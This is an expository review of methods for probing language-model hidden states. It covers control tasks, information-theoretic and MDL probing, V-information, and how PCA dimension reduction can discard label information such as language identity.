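Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that this does not hold. Their method has no separate classifier. They give GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, a sentence followed by the word to be labelled, and the model has to produce the label as its next token. Training leaves GPT-2's weights frozen and adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the sentence.

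They compared this with ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

| Probe | Part of speech, trained (%) | Control, trained (%) | Part of speech, random (%) | Control, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, prompting's part-of-speech accuracy was close to the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. This suggests that the probe has very little ability to learn the task on its own. The other standard check, the control task, suggests the opposite. Prompting had the highest control-task accuracy of the three probes, 74.48%, so it was the least selective (19.8 points, against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe).

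Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Replacing the trained network with a random one lowered it for all three probes, with a drop of 67 points for prompting. This is presumably because a trained model makes it easier to tell which word is which.

This objection seems right, and Hewitt and Liang's own results support it. Their linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's upper layer and 26.0 on the lower one. They attribute the difference to a property of the hidden states, which is that word identity is harder to read from the upper layer.

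This doesn't show that prompting is the better probe. The prefix works through the network's own layers, so random weights may stop it from working, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that prompting's poor result on the random network needs further study. The comparison between the other two probes is also confounded, since the linear probe received only the last layer while the MLP received a learned mixture of layers.

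### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between hidden state and label. A probe's expected loss is the label's entropy given the hidden state, plus a non-negative penalty for the mismatch between the probe's predictions and the true label distribution, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. They conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from hidden states that contain the information.

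Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction. They write the loss as

$$H(Y) - I(Y;X) + \text{mismatch}$$

and note that it can be low either because the information is high or because the mismatch is small. But the mismatch can't be negative, so an expected loss of $L$ bits guarantees at least $H(Y) - L$ bits of mutual information. The ambiguous case is a high loss, where the information may be missing or the probe may have failed to find it.

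Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity, if measured in log-loss, is nearly equivalent to the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues, which compares the hidden state with a degraded version of itself. They tested this on more than 10,000 probe settings and report that the two criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 is perfect agreement. They consider these high because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion correlate about as much (0.06 to 0.18), but since all these correlations are low, a more natural reading is that none of the measures agree much.

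The argument for the strongest probe has an awkward consequence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. This is a mild assumption if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and it means that one could in principle recover the sentence $S$ from BERT's vectors. Then

$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(Y;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(Y;S)$$

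where each "≥" is the data processing inequality. The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on training, so an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct would do equally well. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about the language and not about the model.

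Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, but they leave open how to define ease. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if it has enough units. Their own probes were far from perfect, and extracted more part-of-speech information from BERT than from context-free word embeddings in only five of eleven languages.

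### An observer with limited data

Ease could also mean how few examples an observer needs. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that Shannon's observer already knows the true probabilities. They replace this observer with one who starts from a prior belief and learns from a dataset $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

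$$I_\theta(X \to Y \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid X, \mathbf{d}_N)$$

Each term on the right is the observer's expected log-loss on new text after learning from the $N$ examples. The observer sees the hidden state only in the term that contains $X$.

This quantity can be negative. Take two independent fair coins and an observer who, before seeing any data, believes there is a 2/3 chance that they match. When predicting one coin without looking at the other, the observer says 50/50 and loses 1 bit. After looking at the other coin, the observer loses 0.58 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, an average of 1.08, so the other coin has provided −0.08 bits of information.

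Processing can also increase Bayesian mutual information, so a hidden state may give the observer more information than the original sentence. As the amount of data grows, the measure approaches the V-information for the observer's family of predictors, or the full mutual information if that family includes the true distribution.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on anything from one example to a whole treebank in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. On part of speech, they compared random word vectors with fastText, whose trained word vectors also ignore context. Both identify the word, so in theory they contain the same information. The random vectors needed much more data, but the information extracted from them slowly approached the fastText level, most clearly in English. Among the contextual models, ALBERT's information was easier to extract in English than BERT's or RoBERTa's.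 On a harder task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the measured information was negative for all three contextual models when data were scarce, because the probes overfitted the models' high-dimensional vectors.

The framework gives a sensible reason to prefer hidden states to raw text, but its results depend on the prior and the amount of data as well as on the kind of probe. Pimentel and Cotterell couldn't compute the full Bayesian update for an MLP, so they used the single most probable set of weights instead. In practice, this approximation comes close to plotting an ordinary probe's held-out loss against the size of its training set.

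### Counting the bits in a message

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This number reflects both the probe's final quality and the effort of training it. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. The paper's "online code" works as follows.

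1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. They divide the data into 11 blocks. The opening block is 0.1% of the dataset, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far.
2. Alice sends the labels in the opening block without any prediction. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. Since they use the same data, seed and procedure, they end up with identical probes, and Alice never has to send the weights.
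4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
5. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on those labels, the total length for $S$ blocks is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

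Voita and Titov used the same corpus as Hewitt and Liang, with 45 tags and about 950,000 training labels. The first block has roughly 950 labels and takes about 5,200 bits to encode. If the probe can learn a regularity from few examples, almost all of the remaining labels take few bits each. Arbitrary tags keep taking more bits for longer, because the probe has to be trained on each word before it can predict that word's tag.

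They probed ELMo with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each:

| ELMo layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Part-of-speech code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Lower | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Upper | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the lower layer, the code for part of speech takes about 0.1 bits per label and the code for the control task more than 0.5, although the accuracies are less than six points apart. On the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on part of speech, but the control code is still much longer. The higher control accuracy seems reasonable, because an embedding identifies the word, which determines its control tag but leaves some parts of speech ambiguous. Voita and Titov, however, count this as a case where accuracy gives the wrong answer.

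Their case that code length is more stable than accuracy is stronger. Changing only the random seed could change which ELMo layer had the higher part-of-speech accuracy, but the layers' code lengths stayed well apart. On the embedding layer, the part-of-speech code was shorter than the control code in all ten probe settings tested, while which task had the higher accuracy depended on the setting.

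They also tried a code that counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. After training on the lower layer, the part-of-speech probe had 55 and 35 units left at the points where the control probe had 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar results overall but sometimes differed on which layer was best. For named entities, the code that counts the weights gave a shorter description for the lower layer (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code gave a shorter one for the upper layer (26 against 27).

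Description length goes to infinity as the dataset grows, which Pimentel and Cotterell raise as an objection, but this is mainly because there are more labels to send. Dividing by the number of labels solves this, and Voita and Titov already report compression relative to a code that makes no predictions. Hewitt and colleagues raise a more serious limitation, which is that the researcher still has to choose a family of probes before computing a code length.

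### A probe shaped like part of the model

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the model component that takes the hidden states as input, because a model can only use what its own components can extract. In a language model, the last layer's hidden states go into a linear output layer with a softmax, so the matching probe is an ordinary linear probe.

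They tested the idea on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide how much each word draws on the others. A head computes a score for each pair of words $i$ and $j$ from their hidden states $r_i$ and $r_j$,

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j)$$

and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The probe has the same form but starts with random matrices $K$ and $Q$, and learns to make the weights match the grammatical links between words. The probability of a whole syntax tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the total for all possible trees. The family $\mathcal{V}$ contains every distribution over trees that a head of that size can compute.

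For English, the hidden states contain an estimated 31.2 bits about a sentence's tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. Forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as in an earlier type of syntax probe, reduced the best result to 23 bits. The earlier probes had therefore underestimated how much of this information an attention head could extract. The 31.2-bit estimate comes from a trained network, so if that network missed some information, the share available to the heads is lower than it looks.

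With BERT's own weights instead of newly trained ones, no attention head produced anything close to a syntax tree. So the heads could extract most of the tree, but this experiment gives no evidence that they do.

The principle is harder to apply to part of speech in the middle layers. The feedforward network is the component that processes each token's hidden state separately, and it is usually several times wider than that state. A matching probe would therefore be a very large MLP, the kind Hewitt and Liang found least selective. Later layers can also process the network's output further, so no single component sets the limit for the model.

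### What V-information settles

Most of these positions correspond to a choice of $\mathcal{V}$ in V-information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, V-information equals the mutual information that the strongest probe is meant to estimate. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains the functions an attention head can compute, V-information is the quantity underlying the 28.0-bit figure. With unlimited data and successful training, the online code's length per label approaches the V-entropy for the chosen family.

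V-information also removes part of the disagreement about whether the probe has "learned the task", because everything the best probe in $\mathcal{V}$ can extract counts as information in the hidden state. If the word can be identified from the hidden states, and probes in $\mathcal{V}$ can map words to tags, the measure includes what the word's identity tells us about its tag. A researcher who wants to exclude that information should condition on the word rather than use a weaker probe, which would lose other information as well.

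The theory doesn't determine which probe family $\mathcal{V}$ is right. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't name one, and say the choice should rest on reasons from outside the theory. They treat $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how the hidden states encode a property, so finding a lot of V-information with linear probes supports the hypothesis that the encoding is linear. V-information also doesn't account for how many examples the probe needed, which matters if ease of extraction is defined by the amount of data.

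The choice can change rankings in real models too. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with untrained recurrent layers placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings:

| Representation | Linear accuracy (%) | MLP accuracy (%) | Linear selectivity | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 97.1 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, lower layer | 97.2 | 97.3 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, upper layer | 96.6 | 97.0 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

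The upper layer scores 0.3 points above the untrained layers with a linear probe and 0.1 points below them with an MLP, but both gaps may be noise. Changing the criterion has a clearer effect. The upper layer ranks above the lower layer on selectivity with both probes, but below it on accuracy and description length.

Much larger reversals occur for language identity. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish ten languages. With the full hidden state, accuracy was at least 96% at every layer of every model. When the probes could read only the directions with the most variance, accuracy in the middle layers of several models fell to about 9%, roughly chance. Both sets of probes are linear, but limiting the directions they can read makes $\mathcal{V}$ smaller, and this is enough to make the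 language label seem absent from those layers.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the probe in work on whether multilingual models work internally in English. A probe that directly groups the hidden states detects language structure earlier, and with a weaker bias towards English, than methods that decode the states into output words. For language identity, the choice between a linear probe and an MLP matters much less if the probes read the full hidden state. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports an average accuracy gap of less than one percentage point between the two.

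## What happens when the hidden states are reduced to fewer dimensions first?

A probe trained on fewer dimensions takes less compute and is less likely to overfit, but reducing the hidden states first can also remove information about the label. The usual method, PCA, keeps the directions along which the hidden states vary most and ignores the labels. It can therefore discard a direction that separates two languages almost perfectly if the hidden states vary much more in other directions.

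### Why researchers use PCA

PCA subtracts the average hidden state from every vector and finds the direction along which the results vary most. It then finds the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first, and continues until it has as many directions as there are dimensions. These directions are the principal components. Some researchers keep a fixed number of them. Others keep the smallest number $k$ that reaches a chosen share of the variance, such as 98%:

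$$\frac{v_1 + \dots + v_k}{v_1 + \dots + v_D} \ge 0.98$$

Here $v_j$ is the variance along component $j$, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. The components that PCA keeps span the principal subspace, and the discarded ones span the residual subspace.

Reducing the hidden states to fewer dimensions first saves storage. For 100,000 tokens, hidden states with 5,120 dimensions take up about 2 GB per layer, while 64 components take up about 26 MB. Some methods are also impractical without this reduction. Fitting a Gaussian distribution to one language's hidden states means estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances in 4,096 dimensions, but only three in two dimensions.

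Another reason to reduce the dimensions is to limit overfitting. A linear probe for 17 part-of-speech tags has 69,649 parameters with 4,096-dimensional hidden states as input, but only 1,105 with 64 components. Yao, Anand and colleagues kept 64 components in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) to reduce noise and make comparisons between probes more stable. One of their datasets had only 384 training examples, so a probe on the full hidden states could easily have overfitted.

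Yao and colleagues also cite a widely held view that a small number of components captures most of the variation relevant to a task. Using PCA before probing relies on this assumption, which can fail even in very simple networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, one linear and the other highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. Plots of the top components showed clear clusters for the linear feature and no clear pattern for the nonlinear one.

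The gap exists partly because features that a network learns early tend to take up more variance, and training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear feature can also take several forms that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more directions. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), adding easy features made the hard one progressively more difficult to see. Keeping enough components to explain 98% of the variance would still preserve most of a feature that explains 5%, so the immediate danger is to plots and to analyses that keep very few components. But a useful feature could explain less than 2%, and this cut could then remove it.

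Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that typical methods of reducing dimensions can account for much of the variance but still discard much of the information, which lies in many weak but reliable dimensions.

### PCA makes the probe family smaller

A linear probe on the principal components is also a linear probe on the full hidden state, with some of its freedom removed. Let $x$ be the hidden state, $\mu$ the average hidden state, and $P$ the matrix whose rows are the $k$ components that PCA keeps. The reduced vector is $z = P(x - \mu)$. If a probe gives a label the score $w^\top z + b$, then

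$$w^\top z + b = (P^\top w)^\top x + \left(b - w^\top P\mu\right)$$

The right-hand side is a linear score on the original hidden state with weights $P^\top w$. These weights lie in the principal subspace, so the probe gives zero weight to every direction in the residual subspace. Yao and colleagues use this identity to convert their probes back to the full space.

The family of probes on the components is therefore a subset of the family on the full hidden states. Since a subset can't have a lower best loss than the full family, PCA can't raise the true V-information. The same is true for MLPs whose first layer is unrestricted, because that layer's weights can include the projection.

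Reducing the dimensions can still raise an estimate from a finite sample. By a standard large-sample approximation, a fitted probe with $p$ free parameters has an expected held-out loss about $p/2N$ nats above that of the best probe in its family, where $N$ is the number of independent training examples. With 17 tags, each dimension adds 16 free parameters, because only the differences between the tags' scores matter. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 64 removes 64,512 parameters, which reduces this excess loss by about 0.047 bits with a million training tokens. If the discarded directions add less V-information than that to the kept ones, the reduced probe will have the higher estimate on average, although its true V-information is no higher.

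So a better score after PCA means that the full probe had too little data or too little regularisation, not that PCA added information or made it easier to extract in the sense that V-information measures.

### A direction with 1.2% of the variance

Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, and half the tokens are French and half Finnish. The first coordinate has a variance of 400 and is unrelated to language. The second is normally distributed within each language, with a variance of 1 and a mean of +2 for French and −2 for Finnish.

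In the second coordinate, the distance between the means contributes 4 to the variance and the noise contributes 1, for a total of 5. That is 1.2% of the hidden state's total variance of 405. The first coordinate has the other 98.8%, so a rule that keeps 98% of the variance keeps the first coordinate and drops the second.

A linear probe on the full hidden state can identify the language from the sign of the second coordinate. It makes a mistake when the noise is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time. The best probe sets the log-odds of French to four times the second coordinate. Its average loss is 0.09 bits, so the V-information is 0.91 bits out of a possible 1. After the reduction, the remaining coordinate is independent of language, so the V-information is 0 bits for every family of probes, including the largest MLP.

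The result depends on the variance of the irrelevant coordinate. If that variance were 240 instead of 400, it would make up just under 98% of the total, and PCA would keep both coordinates. The V-information after reduction would then be 0.91 bits, even though the hidden state encodes language in the same way. If a model adds variance in an unrelated direction between one layer and the next, probe accuracy after PCA can fall from near-perfect to chance at the later layer.

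### Scaling and weight penalties

An ordinary linear probe doesn't depend on the units of the hidden state, because dividing a coordinate by 20 and multiplying its weight by 20 leaves every prediction unchanged. PCA, however, depends on the relative scale of the coordinates. If the researcher first divides each of the two coordinates in the example by its standard deviation, both have variance 1, and a 98% cut keeps both.

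Standardisation works so well here only because the language difference lies along a single coordinate. In a real model, the difference may be spread across hundreds of coordinates. Standardising them changes which directions PCA keeps, but doesn't guarantee that it keeps the ones that separate the languages. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (2022), a review of the use of PCA on brain recordings, describes a similar effect of scale. Neurons that fire more often also tend to vary more, so the components may mostly describe the most active neurons.

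Weight penalties also depend on scale. To limit overfitting, researchers often add an $L_2$ penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared weights, to a probe's loss. Suppose the multiple is 0.0005 and the loss is in nats. The best probe in the example has a weight of 4 on the second coordinate, which adds a penalty of only 0.008 nats, so a penalised probe still gets about 0.9 bits.

If we divide every hidden state by 20, the same predictions require a weight of 80 and a penalty of 3.2 nats, far more than the 0.69 nats the probe would lose by guessing. The best compromise is a weight of about 15. The estimated V-information falls to 0.65 bits because the predictions are less confident, but the accuracy stays at 97.7% because the boundary between the two languages hasn't moved.

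A penalty restricts the family to probes with small weights, but a probe needs large weights to use a direction with little variance. Researchers who report bits from a penalised probe should therefore say how they scaled the hidden states and how strong the penalty was.

### Language identity in 21 models

Something much like the invented example happens in real models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann examined 21 language models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are multilingual, while OPT is trained mainly on English. They used 1,012 sentences, each translated into the same ten languages, so differences in topic or genre can't explain how a probe tells the languages apart.

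Holmström and colleagues investigated why different measures of how much languages share a representation disagree. They suspected anisotropy, in which hidden states crowd into a narrow cone and most of their variance lies in a few directions. To measure it at each layer, they counted the components needed to explain 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two. They also computed the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states, which is 1 when all the states point the same way.

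| Model | Dimensions | Components for 98% | Components for 90% | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 20 | 2 | 0.86 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 1,702 | 1,015 | 0.90 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 3,477 | 2,144 | 0.99 |

Each model's component count is for the layer where its languages seemed most mixed. Because the procedure always keeps at least two components, a count of 2 may mean that a single direction held 98% of the variance. A few coordinates with extreme values (outlier dimensions) can produce such a direction.

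The two measures of anisotropy can give very different results. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but OPT-6.7B needs 3,477 components and Qwen3-8B needs only 2. A high cosine can come from a large offset that all the hidden states share, and PCA subtracts this offset first. The number of components is therefore the more useful warning for a researcher who plans to use PCA.

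Holmström and colleagues then trained three linear probes at every layer to identify the language, one on the full hidden state, one on the principal subspace alone, and one on the residual subspace alone. The probes had an $L_2$ penalty, and the researchers left the features unstandardised to keep the three spaces on the same scale. They trained the probes on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest.

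In the middle layers of BLOOM (from 1.1 billion parameters up), Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the probe on the principal subspace did no better than guessing. The probe on the residual subspace reached 96–99% accuracy in the same layers (the paper's appendix gives 99% or more), so the discarded 2% of the variance contained nearly everything a linear probe could use to tell the languages apart. This reversal occurred in layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B, layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3-3B, and a band of 19 to 23 layers in the Qwen3 models.

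These results are accuracies, so they allow only a rough estimate of how many of the 3.32 bits available for ten languages each probe recovered. If a probe's confidence matches its accuracy and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine languages, 96% accuracy corresponds to about 2.95 bits and 99% to about 3.2 bits. The probe on the principal subspace would recover close to zero bits.

The reversal was only partial in BLOOM-560M, where the lowest accuracy in the principal subspace was 77%, and it didn't occur at any layer of XGLM or OPT. In those two model families, the principal subspace contained hundreds or thousands of components, its probe was about as accurate as the full probe, and the residual probe did poorly. The poor residual accuracy is a little hard to interpret because a weight penalty restricts low-variance directions most, but the close match between the other two probes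 shows that PCA discarded little useful information.

The probes don't establish that language identity moves in the middle layers, although Holmström and colleagues describe it as "relocated" to the residual subspace there. In the two-coordinate example, raising the variance of the irrelevant coordinate from 240 to 400 shifts language from the principal subspace to the residual one, even though the language coordinate doesn't change. The directions that separate languages in BLOOM or Qwen3 may likewise have stayed the same while the variance along another direction grew. Comparing the probes' weights from layer to layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

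### How the cut affects a measure of shared language

The reduction also matters for methods that don't use probes. An earlier method by Shani and Basirat reduces the hidden states while keeping 98% of their variance, fits one Gaussian to each language, and compares how well each Gaussian fits each token. Holmström and colleagues used it to measure the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own language's. A high share is supposed to mean that the languages overlap in the model.

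If the directions PCA keeps contain no information about language, however, the ten Gaussians nearly coincide and a token's own language ranks first only about one time in ten, so the expected score is 0.9. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 and SmolLM3-3B scored 0.89, about what the method would produce if PCA had removed the language information. XGLM-4.5B scored 0.03, although its languages were well mixed by another measure, based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full space.

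Training can also change how many components PCA keeps. BLOOM-560M needed 20 components to explain 98% of the variance at the layer where its languages overlapped most. After instruction fine-tuning, the corresponding layer needed only 2, and the overlap score rose from 0.21 to 0.84. The nearest-neighbour measure also rose, from 0.25 to 0.37, so the model probably changed, but much of the larger rise in the overlap score may come from keeping fewer components.

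Variance was most concentrated in Qwen3 and SmolLM3, which were also the best at applying what they learned from English training data to other languages, so the concentration is not necessarily a defect in the models.

Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, adapted Shani and Basirat's framework to 25 Arabic dialects and the standard language. Clusters of hidden states matched the dialect labels poorly. The normalised mutual information between clusters and labels, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, averaged about 0.1 in the multilingual model mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM. A linear probe could still predict the dialect better than chance. Arabic dialects share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so some of the overlap between clusters is probably real. The experiment doesn't separate real overlap from overlap caused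 by the method, but it shows that overlapping clusters aren't evidence that the hidden states lack information about a label.

### When 64 components were enough

PCA can preserve the information a probe needs to predict a label. Yao and colleagues trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information, in posts from Twitter and Reddit. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random rhetorical question above a random informational one. For one type of probe, the scores with 64 PCA components and with the full hidden states differed by less than one percentage point across models and layers.

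That probe, diffMean, involves no training. It subtracts the average hidden state of the informational questions from that of the rhetorical ones, and scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. DiffMean is a weak test of what PCA discards because it doesn't adjust for how noisy each direction is.

In the French and Finnish example, with 200 tokens per language, the averages on the irrelevant coordinate typically differ by about 2 by chance. Since diffMean uses this difference as a weight, the coordinate adds noise with a standard deviation of about 40 to the scores, while the real language difference separates the two groups by only 16. DiffMean's AUROC on the full hidden state is therefore about 0.61, and dropping the language coordinate lowers it only slightly. Dropping it would lower a properly trained linear probe's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.5.

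Yao and colleagues also trained two other linear probes, but only on the 64 components. These probes had an AUROC of around 0.85–0.9 on the Twitter data and 0.8–0.85 on the Reddit data, so the 64 components clearly contain a lot of information about rhetorical questions. It is not known whether the full hidden states contain more. Yao and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the 64th component holds well under 1% of the variance and later ones hold even less. But 5,000 further components with 0.01% each would together hold half of the variance, and in the Holmström study the information about language was in the last 2% of the variance.

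Keeping a fixed number of components does avoid one problem with keeping just enough to explain 98% of the variance. A single dominant direction can reach that threshold by itself, so all the other directions are dropped. When 64 components are kept, 63 remain for the other directions.

### Letting the label choose the dimensions

A researcher who wants few dimensions can instead choose them by how well they predict the label. The simplest way is to limit the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix. A probe of rank $d$ reads the hidden state through $d$ directions, which training selects along with the rest of the probe. A linear probe on $d$ principal components also has rank at most $d$, but PCA has already fixed its directions. The families are therefore nested, and so are their values of V-information:

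$$I_{\text{PCA-}d} \le I_{\text{rank-}d} \le I_{\text{full}}$$

In the two-coordinate example with $d = 1$, these are 0, 0.91 and 0.91 bits.

The added freedom brings back some of the risk of overfitting. With 17 tags and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe on 10 principal components has 187 parameters. A probe of rank 10 written as two matrices has about 41,000, because it also learns the ten directions.

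Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used this approach to find how many dimensions are needed to predict part of speech. They trained a projection to $d$ dimensions together with an MLP that predicted the tag from the result, and increased $d$ until accuracy came within five percentage points of the best achievable for the layer being probed. They did the same for Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a randomly drawn tag.

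| Representation | Part of speech: accuracy (%) | Dimensions | Control task: accuracy (%) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, embedding | 92 | 6 | 95 | 256 |
| ELMo, lower layer | 93 | 5 | 88 | 256 |
| ELMo, upper layer | 93 | 6 | 82 | 256 |
| BERT, embedding | 81 | 4 | 77 | 26 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 84 | 5 | 80 | 128 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 88 | 6 | 80 | 128 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 88 | 7 | 75 | 256 |
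| BERT, layer 12 | 85 | 10 | 68 | 256 |

Predicting part of speech takes 4 to 10 dimensions, while predicting random tags takes 26 to 256. Hernandez and Andreas point out that anisotropy can't explain the low numbers for part of speech, because it would affect both tasks. In many layers, an even smaller subspace inside the part-of-speech subspace was enough to distinguish kinds of noun or kinds of verb.

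A tolerance of five points is large, though. On English newspaper text, that is the whole difference in accuracy between a tagger that ignores context and the best taggers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe of rank 10 scored 97.0% on ELMo's lower layer, against 93% for the five-dimensional probe here, so the last few points seem to need more dimensions. The number of dimensions needed is also a poor guide to how many separate features the model has, because even a linear probe can separate 45 tags in two dimensions by placing them around a circle, if the noise is small enough.

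### Choosing individual neurons

Intrinsic probing looks for a small set of individual coordinates, or neurons, that predict the label. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, applied a method developed by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues to BLOOM models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They looked for the 50 neurons that best predict a grammatical feature such as part of speech.

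With 1,024 neurons there are about $10^{85}$ possible sets of 50, far too many to try. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a single linear probe while randomly including or leaving out each neuron, so that it learned to predict from many subsets. They then built the set one neuron at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the probe's log-probability on validation data. Because the criterion is log-probability, this is an approximate search for the 50 neurons with the highest V-information. All forms of a word, such as "eat" and "ate", went into the same part of the data, so the probe couldn't score well by memorising words.

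The purpose was to see whether the models use the same neurons for the same feature in different languages. In the smallest model, the sets for two languages overlapped on average by 7% for grammatical case, 8% for mood and 15% for tense. If these percentages are the share of the 50 neurons that two languages have in common, random sets would overlap by about 5%, so the result for case is barely above chance. Overlap was highest for number and gender.

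The choice of 50 neurons is a compromise between performance and computation, so it doesn't show how much space a feature occupies. When Hernandez and Andreas restricted their probes to individual neurons, the part-of-speech probe needed more than half of them to come within five points of the best accuracy. A feature can lie in a few directions that each involve hundreds of neurons.

A recent alternative is to first convert the hidden states into different features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features, or latents, out of a large collection. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained one probe per part of speech on such latents. Each probe relied on a limited group of latents, and probes for open classes such as nouns and verbs generally used more than probes for closed classes such as determiners.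 Together, the selected latents preserved most of the information needed to tell all the tags apart.

### How many dimensions does language identity need?

The average hidden states of two languages lie on a line, those of three lie in a plane, and those of $n$ languages span at most $n-1$ dimensions. So if languages differ only in their averages, nine dimensions are always enough to capture the differences among ten languages.

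Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings*, measured this in two multilingual transformers, mBERT (104 languages) and XLM-R (100 languages). They used two methods that rank directions by how well they separate labelled groups. One, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), compares the distance between group averages with the spread within each group. In the French and Finnish example, LDA would choose the second coordinate, because the irrelevant one has a large spread but no distance between the averages.

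Liang and colleagues then trained probes on different blocks of the ranked directions to tell pairs of languages apart. Blocks further down the ranking were less useful, and after about 100 dimensions they were no better than randomly chosen ones. The researchers conclude that information about language identity occupies roughly as many dimensions as there are languages.

This number partly reflects the methods. For $n$ languages, LDA can find at most $n-1$ useful directions, a limit Liang and colleagues credit to Fisher, and they prove a limit of $n+1$ for DensRay. Neither method could have found 300 dimensions of language information in a model with 100 languages. Both detect differences between averages, so they would miss languages that have the same average but a different spread. It is more informative that the ranked directions stay useful almost up to the limit, because this rules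 out language identity lying along only one direction or a handful.

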